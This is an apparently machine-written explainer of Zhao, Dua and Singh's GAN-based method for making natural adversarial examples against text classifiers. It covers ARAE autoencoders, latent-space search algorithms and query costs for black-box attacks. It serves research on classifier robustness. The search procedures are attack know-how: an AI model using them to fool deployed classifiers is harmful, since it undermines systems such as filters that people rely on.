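# Generating natural adversarial examples for text with a generative adversarial network (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017)

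## What is an adversarial example, and why is one hard to make for text?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or the name of an animal for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly, then mislabels it after a change too small for a person to see.

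In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) proposed a way to produce adversarial examples for both text and images. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in October 2017 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. For text, their method uses a generative model to write new sentences close to the original, rather than editing the original itself, and looks for one that changes the classifier's answer. It takes this indirect approach because sentences are harder to alter for this purpose than images.

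The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could alter a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to an image. The altered images often caused errors in other networks too, including ones trained on different pictures.

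An adversarial example must change the classifier's answer from right to wrong without changing the correct answer. A computer can test whether the classifier's answer changed by running the classifier again, but only someone who understands the input can judge whether the correct answer stayed the same (label preservation). Zhao and colleagues use the word "adversary" more loosely, for any generated input that the classifier labels differently from the original. Such an input can be a genuine adversarial example, or it can be a sentence whose meaning has changed and which the classifier has labelled correctly.

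### Small changes to pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes an adversarial image in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct class, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $J$ is the training loss, which grows as the network's output gets further from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size, so every pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

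A tiny $\epsilon$ is enough because the changes to individual pixels add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights of about 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, each pixel contributes only about 0.005 on average, but the sum shifts by about 3.9. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, at which people can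 still read the digits. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Why the recipe fails for words

A pixel value can change by a hundredth and remain valid, but a word is an entry in a vocabulary, and no word lies one hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". A neural network converts each word into a vector of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient with respect to that vector, but moving the vector along the gradient will almost never produce a vector that belongs to a word. Rounding the result to the nearest word either restores the original or substitutes a different word, which a reader will notice.

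The replacement may also change what the sentence means. Attackers who alter images rely on the change being small enough that a panda is still a panda. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, pointed out that a small edit to a sentence may not preserve its meaning. They compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The two sentences differ only by a name and a digit, but they report different events. Jia and Liang wrote that a paraphrase would be the close equivalent of pixel noise, but that reliable paraphrases are hard to generate because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

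FGSM also requires the attacker to have access to the model's internals, for any kind of input, because it uses the model's gradient. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs but has no access to parameters or gradients. Anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet has only this black-box access.

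In some black-box attacks, the attacker sees the model's confidence score for each class and can use the scores to guide edits. An edit that lowers the correct class's score from 0.9 to 0.7 is progress, even if the label stays the same. In a hard-label attack, which NIST calls "decision-based", the attacker sees only the class the model chooses, and learns nothing from an edit until that class changes. In *LBA*, a recent attack of this kind, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) consider hard-label access the more practical assumption because most commercial interfaces don't return scores. They also note that every query costs money and that many near-identical inputs may expose the attacker. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs only the label, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees.

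### Text attacks before October 2017

Zhao and colleagues had little earlier work on text to build on, and they discussed two approaches that bear directly on their own. One was deletion. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's decision. Write $e$ for the text, $D$ for the deleted words and $L$ for the label that the classifier gives. The problem is then

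$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

Trying every combination of words takes far too long for all but very short texts, so Li and colleagues trained a second model by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The model goes through the text and keeps or deletes each word. If the label flips, it receives a reward of $1/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of deleted words, so deleting fewer words gives a larger reward. The reward is also adjusted to favour keeping or deleting neighbouring words together.

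Li and colleagues tested erasure on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, where guests rate a hotel's value, rooms, service and location from 1 to 5. One review contains the words "rate was too high". Deleting "too high" would leave "rate was", which is not a sentence, and would remove the guest's complaint. A classifier that then gave the hotel a better score for value might well be right. These problems make erasure a poor attack, but they didn't matter for Li and colleagues, who wanted to explain which words a decision depends on and carefully distinguished their technique from adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues objected that erasure often leaves text that is ungrammatical or makes no sense, although Li and colleagues had chosen to delete whole words partly because changing the numbers inside a word's vector might damage the text.

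Jia and Liang did the opposite and added words. They worked with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. According to one paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. They appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model had answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After the sentence was added, it answered "Jeff Dean". The added sentence does not contradict the paragraph, so the correct answer is still "John Elway".

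Sentences like this one cut the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75.4 to 36.4 across sixteen models. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from scoring each question on the worst of up to five versions. With one randomly chosen sentence per paragraph, people scored 89.2.

This is strong evidence, and it took a good deal of manual work to get. Jia and Liang wrote about 50 rules for turning a question into a statement and assigned a fake answer by hand to each of 26 answer types. Five crowdworkers then repaired the grammar of each sentence and three more filtered the results. The rules start from a question, so they are of no use on a task without one. Jia and Liang also tried an automatic version that searched for any ten words that would do damage. It pushed the average for four models down to 6.7, but the ten words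 were gibberish, and the search needed the models' probabilities and sometimes thousands of queries per example. (Attacks that replace words with synonyms, now the most common sort, mostly came after 2017.)

### Textual entailment

Zhao and colleagues chose textual entailment, also called natural language inference, as their text classification task. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it.

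Their sentences came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, assembled from 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The instructions gave this example:

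| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

The sentences are short and literal, which suits a generative model. Hypotheses average 8.3 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks. But an attacker has to preserve the label, and a one-word change can alter it. Replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" in the first hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction. People also disagree about the labels of unaltered pairs. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each pair in about a tenth of the corpus, all five labels agreed on only 58% of the pairs, though at least three agreed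 on 98%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral class.

### Searching among vectors instead of editing words

Zhao and colleagues approached this problem with a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) had introduced three years earlier in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. "Adversarial" has a different sense here and refers to two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into artificial data, such as an image of a digit. The other network, called the critic in the variant that Zhao and colleagues used, learns to tell real data from artificial data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and its opponent to the police. As the opponent improves, the generator has to produce more realistic data, and if training goes well, its output ends up looking like the real data. The training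 data doesn't need to be labeled.

The vectors that go into the generator make up its latent space. Unlike the space of sentences, this space is continuous, so one can move a hundredth of the way from one vector to another, and the generator will produce something at every point. When the inventors generated images at steps along a straight line between two vectors, one digit changed into another across the row of images. Small steps in latent space thus tend to give related data, but moving far enough leads to a different class.

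Zhao and colleagues proposed searching for adversarial examples in a generator's latent space. They train the generator on unlabelled data of the same kind as the classifier's inputs, and train a second network, the inverter, to map an input back to a latent vector. For text, a further model called ARAE converts between sentences and numerical codes. They sample vectors near the original input's vector, turn each into data and run the classifier on the result. Among the samples that change the classifier's answer, they keep the one whose vector is closest to the original. They never edit the input itself. Every candidate comes from the generator, so it should look like real data to the extent that the generator has learned what real data look like.

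Zhao, Dua and Singh illustrated the reasoning with a toy example in two dimensions. All the data lie on a winding curve, and the classifier gives one answer below a horizontal line and another above it. From a point on the curve below the line, the shortest way across is straight up. An attack that follows the gradient may well go that way, but it ends at a spot off the curve, where no data can occur. The curve itself crosses the line further away, to the left. The latent search returns that crossing because it is the nearest one on the curve. The inverter makes the search possible by mapping the curve to a compact cloud of vectors. The search can step in any direction within this cloud, and the generator will still produce a point on the curve. For text, a spot off the curve would be a string of words that nobody would write.

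The toy example is a good argument for staying on the curve to get plausible inputs. But it includes only the classifier's labels, not correct ones, so it gives no reason to think the classifier is wrong about the point where the curve crosses the line.

"Natural" in the paper's title means roughly "likely under a model of the data". A generative adversarial network gives no explicit probability for a sentence, so the search assumes that whatever the generator produces is natural. Hendrycks, Kevin Zhao (not Zhengli Zhao) and colleagues (2019) use the word differently in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, where it refers to real, unmodified photographs. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, removed those that a standard classifier labelled correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, they kept 80. One well-known network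 labelled about 2% of the final 7,500 photographs correctly, while the researchers estimated that people would get about 90% right.

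## How does the method turn a sentence into a vector and back?

The search that Zhao and colleagues proposed must convert sentences to vectors and back. The inverter and the generator are enough for images, but text needs two more networks, an encoder and a decoder, because a generator has trouble producing words directly. Training these four networks doesn't involve the classifier under attack.

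### The generator and the critic

Write $x$ for a real item of data and $z$ for a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution. The generator's output is then $G_\theta(z)$, and the critic $C_\omega$ gives any item, real or artificial, a single number as its score. The subscripts stand for each network's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[C_\omega(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[C_\omega(G_\theta(z))\right]$$

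The first term is the critic's average score for real data, and the second is its average score for the generator's output. Critic updates widen the gap between the two averages, and generator updates narrow it.

The scores of two items may differ by no more than the distance between the items. Otherwise, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. Under this rule, the widest possible gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real and the artificial data. This is also called the earth mover's distance, because it measures the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels.

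Suppose all the real data sit at 0 on a line and the generator's output sits at 3. The best critic then scores the two groups 3 apart, and its score changes steadily along the line, so the generator's gradient points towards the real data. In the original generative adversarial network, a discriminator that separates the two groups perfectly leaves the generator with almost no gradient. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein version in 2017 to make training more stable.

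### The inverter

An ordinary generative adversarial network has no way to find the vector for a given image, and the search has to start from that vector. Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter $I_\gamma$ to supply it, by minimising

$$\min_\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left\|G_\theta(I_\gamma(x)) - x\right\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{L}(z, I_\gamma(G_\theta(z)))\right]$$

The first term measures how far a real item lies from the result of passing it through the inverter and then the generator. The second uses $\mathcal{L}$ to compare a sampled vector with the vector recovered by generating an item from it and inverting that item. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is ordinary distance. For text, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

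Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. If the inverter were trained with only the first, it could map real items to vectors far outside the normal distribution, where the generator was not trained. The second term alone would train the inverter only on the generator's output, so it might do badly on real inputs.

### Why text needs an encoder and a decoder

An image generator learns from the critic's gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift each pixel, but a sentence generator has to pick words from a list, and no gradient passes through that choice. The adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE) avoids this problem. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, first posted in June 2017. This Zhao is Junbo Jake Zhao, not Zhengli Zhao.

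An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from it. ARAE trains an autoencoder on sentences and a generative adversarial network on the codes. The generator produces codes rather than words. These only have to resemble the codes of real sentences, and the decoder turns them into text. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues based their text experiments on the ARAE implementation and added the inverter.

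Their encoder $E_\phi$ maps a sentence to a code of 300 numbers. In ARAE the encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a running state. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues swapped it for a four-layer convolutional network, which processes short windows of neighbouring words, because they found that it gave more coherent sentences. The layers have 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 filters. (The paper lists only three strides and three window widths for these four layers, so the description alone isn't enough to rebuild the encoder.)

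The decoder is an LSTM with a state of 300 numbers. It writes a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it receives the code and gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. The generator and the inverter are small fully connected networks. The generator maps 100 random numbers to a 300-number code, and the inverter maps a code back to 100 numbers.

### Four losses and the order of training

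Training begins with the ARAE networks and repeats three steps, batch after batch. The encoder and decoder first learn to reproduce sentences:

$$\min_{\phi,\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log p_\psi(x \mid E_\phi(x))\right]$$

Here $p_\psi(x \mid E_\phi(x))$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence given that sentence's code. It is a product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it can be low even when each token is likely. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of nine correct tokens, the probability of the whole sentence is only about 0.39.

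Next, the critic learns to tell the codes of real sentences from the generator's codes:

$$\max_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[C_\omega(E_\phi(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[C_\omega(G_\theta(z))\right]$$

This is the Wasserstein objective with codes in place of data. Junbo Zhao and colleagues update the critic five times in every round. To keep its scores from changing too fast, they force each of its weights back into the range from −0.01 to 0.01, a crude way to impose the restriction. The encoder and generator then work together to close the gap that the critic has found:

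$$\min_{\phi,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[C_\omega(E_\phi(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[C_\omega(G_\theta(z))\right]$$

In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the real data are fixed. In ARAE, training also changes the encoder, so the codes of real sentences move towards the generator's codes too. This is the "regularization" in ARAE's name. The generator is a simple network, so its codes form a fairly simple shape, and training pushes the encoder to fit the codes of real sentences to that shape.

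The inverter comes last, once the other networks have finished training:

$$\min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left\|G_\theta(I_\gamma(E_\phi(x))) - E_\phi(x)\right\| + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{JSD}(z, I_\gamma(G_\theta(z)))\right]$$

This is the general inverter loss with the code $E_\phi(x)$ in place of $x$ and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) as the comparison. The first term compares only codes, so two codes can be close by this measure and still decode to different sentences. The decoder appears only in the reconstruction loss, so it is trained only on the encoder's codes, although in the attack it decodes only the generator's.

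### One sentence from end to end

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues trained these networks on sentences of up to ten words from the SNLI corpus. One of their examples is "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach." With the full stop it has nine tokens. If each token enters the encoder as a vector of 300 numbers, as in ARAE, the sentence changes size as follows:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
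| Word vectors | 9 tokens | 9 × 300 numbers |
| Encoder | 9 × 300 numbers | Code of 300 numbers |
| Inverter | Code of 300 numbers | Latent vector $z'$ of 100 numbers |
| Generator | $z'$, or a vector near it | New code of 300 numbers |
| Decoder | New code of 300 numbers | A sentence, one word at a time |

If every network were perfect, feeding $z'$ unchanged to the generator would give back the sentence about the beach. The attack makes small random changes to $z'$ before the generator step. One of these changes produced "Some dogs are running on a grassy field."

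### How well ARAE writes

Junbo Zhao and colleagues compared ARAE's sentences on SNLI with those of an ordinary language model, a network that learns to predict the next word. They trained a separate new language model on 100,000 sentences from each source and measured its perplexity on real sentences, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 82.2 after training on ARAE's sentences, 90.6 after training on the language model's sentences and 27.4 after training on real ones. ARAE therefore covered the variety of the corpus slightly better than the language model did.

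ARAE's sentences were less fluent than the language model's, though. One was "The Two boys in glasses are all girl". A model trained on real text gave ARAE's sentences a score of 44.3 and the language model's a score of 18.8, where lower means more fluent.

Language models write better than ARAE, and Junbo Zhao and colleagues accepted that they may also estimate the probability of text better. But a language model has no single vector for a sentence that one could adjust, so moving smoothly from one sentence to another would mean searching through combinations of words. With ARAE, the researchers could change a sentence's main verb, subject or modifier by adding a fixed offset to its latent vector. Changing the verb to "walking" worked for 85% of sentences, but the test was lenient because they decoded each shifted vector 100 times and counted a success if any result had the new verb. The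 rest of the sentence often changed too. For example, "A man in a tie is sleeping and clapping on balloons" became "A man in a tie is clapping and walking dogs".

### When the sentence comes back different

Imperfect reconstruction can spoil an attack even before the search changes the latent vector. Suppose "There are animals outdoors" passes through all the networks with its latent vector unchanged and comes back as "There are people outdoors". The classifier's prediction may well change, and the method will then record an adversarial example at almost no distance from the original, even though the networks' reconstruction error caused the change.

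ARAE reconstructs sentences less accurately than a plain autoencoder to get a more orderly set of codes. Junbo Zhao and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the negative logarithm of the original sentence's probability, so lower is better. On intact sentences, the plain autoencoder scored 1.06 and ARAE scored 2.19. When they swapped words in the input four times before encoding, ARAE did better, scoring 7.47 against 9.97. ARAE tends to turn a scrambled sentence into a natural one, but not always the original. For example, it reconstructed a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street" as "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine".

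An outside test found much larger errors. Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, trained several autoencoders on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries and asked people to rate how well the reconstructions kept the meaning, from 1 (an unrelated sentence) through 3 (a reasonably good paraphrase) to 5 (a perfect match). ARAE scored 1.48 with its default settings and 3.35 when they changed its settings and training time to match their other models. The same changes raised its BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, from 18.38 to 72.21.

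The same retuning made the sentences that ARAE generated from random vectors less fluent. People rated their fluency at 2.08 out of 5 before retuning and 1.68 after, compared with 4.42 for real sentences. This is a drawback because the method needs to reconstruct the original sentence accurately and also produce fluent sentences from nearby vectors.

ARAE probably does better on SNLI's short photo captions than on news summaries, which are harder. But Cífka and colleagues decoded the encoder's codes directly, while the attack also sends each code through the inverter and generator, which compress its 300 numbers to 100 and expand them again. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues give no reconstruction score for text. They say that the inverter's accuracy matters for searching in the right neighbourhood, and that adjusting its vector afterwards, with the other networks fixed, improved their examples.

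### Sensitive settings and short sentences

The large effect of retuning fits with Junbo Zhao and colleagues' own description of ARAE as "quite sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that a researcher chooses before training. They also noted that they had tried it only on simple structures such as short sentences. When they replaced the generator with a fixed normal distribution, the model kept producing the same samples. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues also had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter to avoid this sort of collapse. Anyone who wants to attack a classifier for another kind of text would have to train and tune the networks again.

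ARAE does worse on longer sentences. In *SALSA-TEXT*, Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018) trained it on news sentences that averaged about 23 words. All six printed samples begin with "A man", and nearly all are about an arrest, a charge or an accusation. A language model trained on ARAE's output had a perplexity of 8,857 on real sentences. When they rebuilt ARAE with transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, the perplexity fell to 1,008. Human raters found the original ARAE slightly more fluent, because they judged each sentence separately and had no reason to penalise repetition. A fluency rating therefore doesn't measure whether a generator covers the range of sentences that an attacker might want to start from.

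### Do nearby vectors give similar sentences?

Even a perfect autoencoder might put unrelated sentences side by side. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, proved a version of this for adversarial autoencoders, a close relative of ARAE in which the codes have to follow a fixed distribution, such as a normal one. Take $n$ sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $n$ available codes $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $\pi$ be any one-to-one pairing of sentences with codes. They showed that the best achievable reconstruction score,

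$$\max_{\psi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\psi\left(x_i \mid c_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

is the same for every pairing. The proof assumes that the encoder can learn any pairing and that the decoder's log-probabilities can't change faster than a fixed rate as the code moves. The intuition is simple. If two sentences trade codes, a decoder that trades its outputs to match does exactly as well. The loss treats each sentence as an arbitrary symbol, so it contains no reward for placing similar sentences together.

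The first test used artificial data, with five clusters of 100 binary sequences each. The adversarial autoencoder reproduced every sequence perfectly but mixed the clusters together in its latent space. The remedy was denoising, which means deleting random words from a sentence and training the network to restore the original. Two similar sentences can become the same damaged text, so the decoder has to consider both as possible originals when it decodes a single code. This is easier when the two sentences' codes are close together. For the binary sequences, random bits were flipped instead of words being deleted, and the five clusters separated.

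Shen and colleagues then ran a test on Yelp restaurant reviews. For each test sentence, they found the ten nearest neighbours by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into another) and checked how many were also neighbours in latent space. The number was 1.5 to 2 times as high with denoising as with the plain adversarial autoencoder. In the plain version's latent space, the neighbours of a review praising an "attentive and personable" waitress included "my cashier did not smile, barely said hello". With ARAE, fewer than 1% of the edit-distance neighbours were also latent neighbours, so few that Shen and colleagues left ARAE off their graph. When they shifted an ARAE code to change the tense of a sentence about an unexpected charge, the decoder produced "amazing egg of the may i actually!"

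Junbo Zhao and colleagues had reported the opposite, that ARAE gives similar codes to sentences that differ by only a few edits. But they compared the similarity of those codes with that of a plain autoencoder's codes, not with the similarity of ARAE's codes for unrelated sentences. ARAE could do well in that comparison by giving all sentences similar codes. The test by Shen and colleagues is better evidence because it ranks a sentence's neighbours against every other sentence.

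The test by Shen and colleagues doesn't settle whether small steps in the 2017 attack's search space give related sentences. Edit distance misses paraphrases that share few words. They also tested ARAE's codes, while the attack uses a different encoder and searches the 100-number vectors that the generator turns into codes. The sentence about dogs on a grassy field shows that small steps among those vectors can give related sentences, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

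Later work has found the same weakness in much better autoencoders, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a vector space that one can search. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed four tokens at a time into one vector and recovered over 99.9% of them, yet a slight change to the vector could produce completely unrelated text. They fixed this by adding noise and randomly hiding parts of the input and the vector during training, and the decoder then stayed accurate under substantial noise. *AURORA-LM* (2026) likewise reports several autoencoders that all reproduce text almost perfectly but differ clearly when noise is added to their vectors.

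Reconstruction is now close to solved for texts far longer than ten words. Pathak, Jain and Berg built an autoencoder from a small pretrained language model in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026). It reproduced 97.4% of news documents of up to 1,024 tokens word for word. It uses 256 vectors of 896 numbers each, or about 224 numbers per token at full length, while the 2017 attack uses 100 numbers for a whole sentence. Pathak and colleagues still describe a trade-off between accuracy, compression and smoothness.

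### What became of adversarial networks for text

Researchers soon questioned whether adversarial training helps with text at all. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared several text-generating adversarial networks with ordinary language models. Earlier comparisons had mostly scored the quality of individual sentences and ignored variety. Lowering a language model's temperature setting makes likely words more dominant, which improves quality but reduces variety. On a standard artificial benchmark where lower scores are better, the adversarial network LeakGAN had scored 7.04 and a language model 9.40. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 brought the language model's score to 5.50. Across the whole range of temperatures, the language models gave better quality for the same variety, and they were easier to train.

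Caccia and colleagues didn't test ARAE, whose decoder learns to predict words much as a language model does, so their result is only indirect evidence against the 2017 method. Cífka and colleagues provide more direct evidence. One of their models was a plain autoencoder with no adversarial training, which keeps its codes on a sphere and adds noise to them. The sentences it generated from random vectors scored 3.07 for fluency, well above those from either version of ARAE.

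Adversarial networks for text have since improved. *InitialGAN* (2022) presents one that beat a conventionally trained language model without any pretraining. But it must generate words one after another during training, which makes it slow on large datasets, whereas a transformer can train on all the words of a sentence at once. Large language models that predict one token at a time now dominate text generation.

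## How does it search for a sentence that changes the classifier's answer?

Once the networks are trained, an attacker can map a sentence to a latent vector and turn any nearby vector into a new sentence, but still has to decide which vectors to try. Zhao and colleagues define the ideal vector exactly, then give two algorithms that search for it by trial and error.

### The definition of an adversary

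Write $x$ for the original sentence and $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier gives it. In textual entailment the classifier also receives the premise, which stays the same throughout. Write $z'$ for the latent vector that the encoder and inverter produce from $x$, and $g(z)$ for the sentence that the generator and decoder produce from a vector $z$. The adversary is then

$$x^* = g(z^*), \quad \text{where} \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - z'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x)$$

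Here $\tilde{z}$ is any candidate vector, and $\|\tilde{z} - z'\|$ is its straight-line distance from $z'$. The condition on the right rules out every candidate whose sentence gets the same answer as the original. The $\arg\min$ selects the nearest remaining candidate, $z^*$, and decoding it gives the adversary $x^*$. The distance from $z'$ to $z^*$ is the latent distance, $\Delta z$.

This definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one also counts. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". The correct answer is neutral, but the simplest of the three classifiers answered contradiction. The search returned "The man is lost at the woods", which changed the classifier's answer to neutral.

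The search measures closeness only by the distance between vectors. It can choose a sentence that differs from the original by four words over one that differs by one word, if the four-word change gives a nearer vector.

### Widening the search one shell at a time

An attacker can't solve this problem exactly, because there are infinitely many vectors to check and a black-box classifier provides no gradient to follow. The simpler of the two algorithms, iterative stochastic search, tries random vectors close to $z'$ and moves outwards until one works:

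1. Get the classifier's answer to the original sentence, compute $z'$, and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw $N$ random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, and add each of them to $z'$.
3. Decode the $N$ results into sentences and run the classifier on each.
4. Keep every sentence whose answer differs from $f(x)$.
5. If there are none, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the sentence whose vector is closest to $z'$.

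For text, Zhao and colleagues set $N$ to 100 and $\Delta r$ to 0.01, so the algorithm tries 100 vectors at distances of up to 0.01, then 100 at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. In three dimensions, each region would be a thin shell. Because the shells are thin, the first success would be at most 0.01 further away than the nearest adversary if the samples covered each shell completely.

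Every round costs $N$ queries, so an adversary at distance $\Delta z$ costs about $N \Delta z / \Delta r$. For images, Zhao and colleagues kept the same $\Delta r$ but raised $N$ to 5,000. These are the costs at distances of roughly the size they report:

| Data | Samples per round | Latent distance | Rounds | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 0.12 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Text | 100 | 0.26 | 26 | 2,600 |
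| Images | 5,000 | 1.24 | 124 | 620,000 |

These figures are rough estimates, because the reported distances came from the faster algorithm described below, and the simple search might have needed more or fewer queries on the same inputs. At 1,200 queries each, the 1,260 sentences that Zhao and colleagues tested would take about 1.5 million queries per classifier. That is a small job for a classifier running on one's own computer, but it would be expensive with a commercial service that charges for each request.

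Some of those queries are wasted because many neighbouring vectors decode to the same sentence, and the algorithm doesn't remove duplicates before querying the classifier. After a failed round, it searches further out but makes no other use of the results. Recent hard-label attacks make more use of past queries. The one by Guo and colleagues, for example, counts how often a change at each word position has flipped the label and uses the counts to choose which candidates to query.

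### Starting wide and working inwards

The second algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range and narrows it. It needs two more settings, an upper limit for the initial range and a maximum number $B$ of empty rounds.

In the wide phase, the algorithm draws $N$ vectors from the whole range of distances between a lower limit $l$, initially 0, and the upper limit $r$. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, the algorithm stores the closest one that does, lowers $r$ to its distance and resets $l$ to 0. If none does, it raises $l$ to the midpoint of the range, so that the next $N$ samples come from the outer half. This phase ends when the range is narrower than $\Delta r$.

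The reset to 0 matters because a round can fail to find an adversarial example in a region that contains one. When the algorithm raises $l$, it stops searching the inner half of the region, but it searches there again if it later finds an example further out.

In the final phase, the algorithm looks for an adversary closer than the best one so far. It draws $N$ vectors from the shell of width $\Delta r$ just inside the current radius. If any of them produces an adversary, it reduces the radius to the distance of the closest one and resets its count of empty rounds to 0. Otherwise, it reduces the radius by $\Delta r$ and adds 1 to the count. It stops after $B$ empty rounds in a row, or when the radius reaches 0, and returns the closest adversary found.

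The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $N$ is 100, $\Delta r$ is 0.01, $B$ is 2 and the initial upper limit is 0.40.

| Round | Range | Closest success | What the algorithm does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.24 | Lowers the upper limit to 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.24 | None | Raises the lower limit to 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 to 0.24 | 0.16 | Lowers the upper limit to 0.16, resets the lower limit to 0 |
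| 4 | 0 to 0.16 | None | Raises the lower limit to 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.08 to 0.16 | None | Raises it to 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.12 to 0.16 | None | Raises it to 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.14 to 0.16 | None | Raises it to 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.15 to 0.16 | None | Raises it to 0.155 and ends the wide phase |
| 9 | 0.15 to 0.16 | None | Counts one empty round, moves in to 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.143 | Moves in to 0.143, resets the count |
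| 11 | 0.133 to 0.143 | None | Counts one empty round, moves in to 0.133 |
| 12 | 0.123 to 0.133 | None | Counts two empty rounds and stops |

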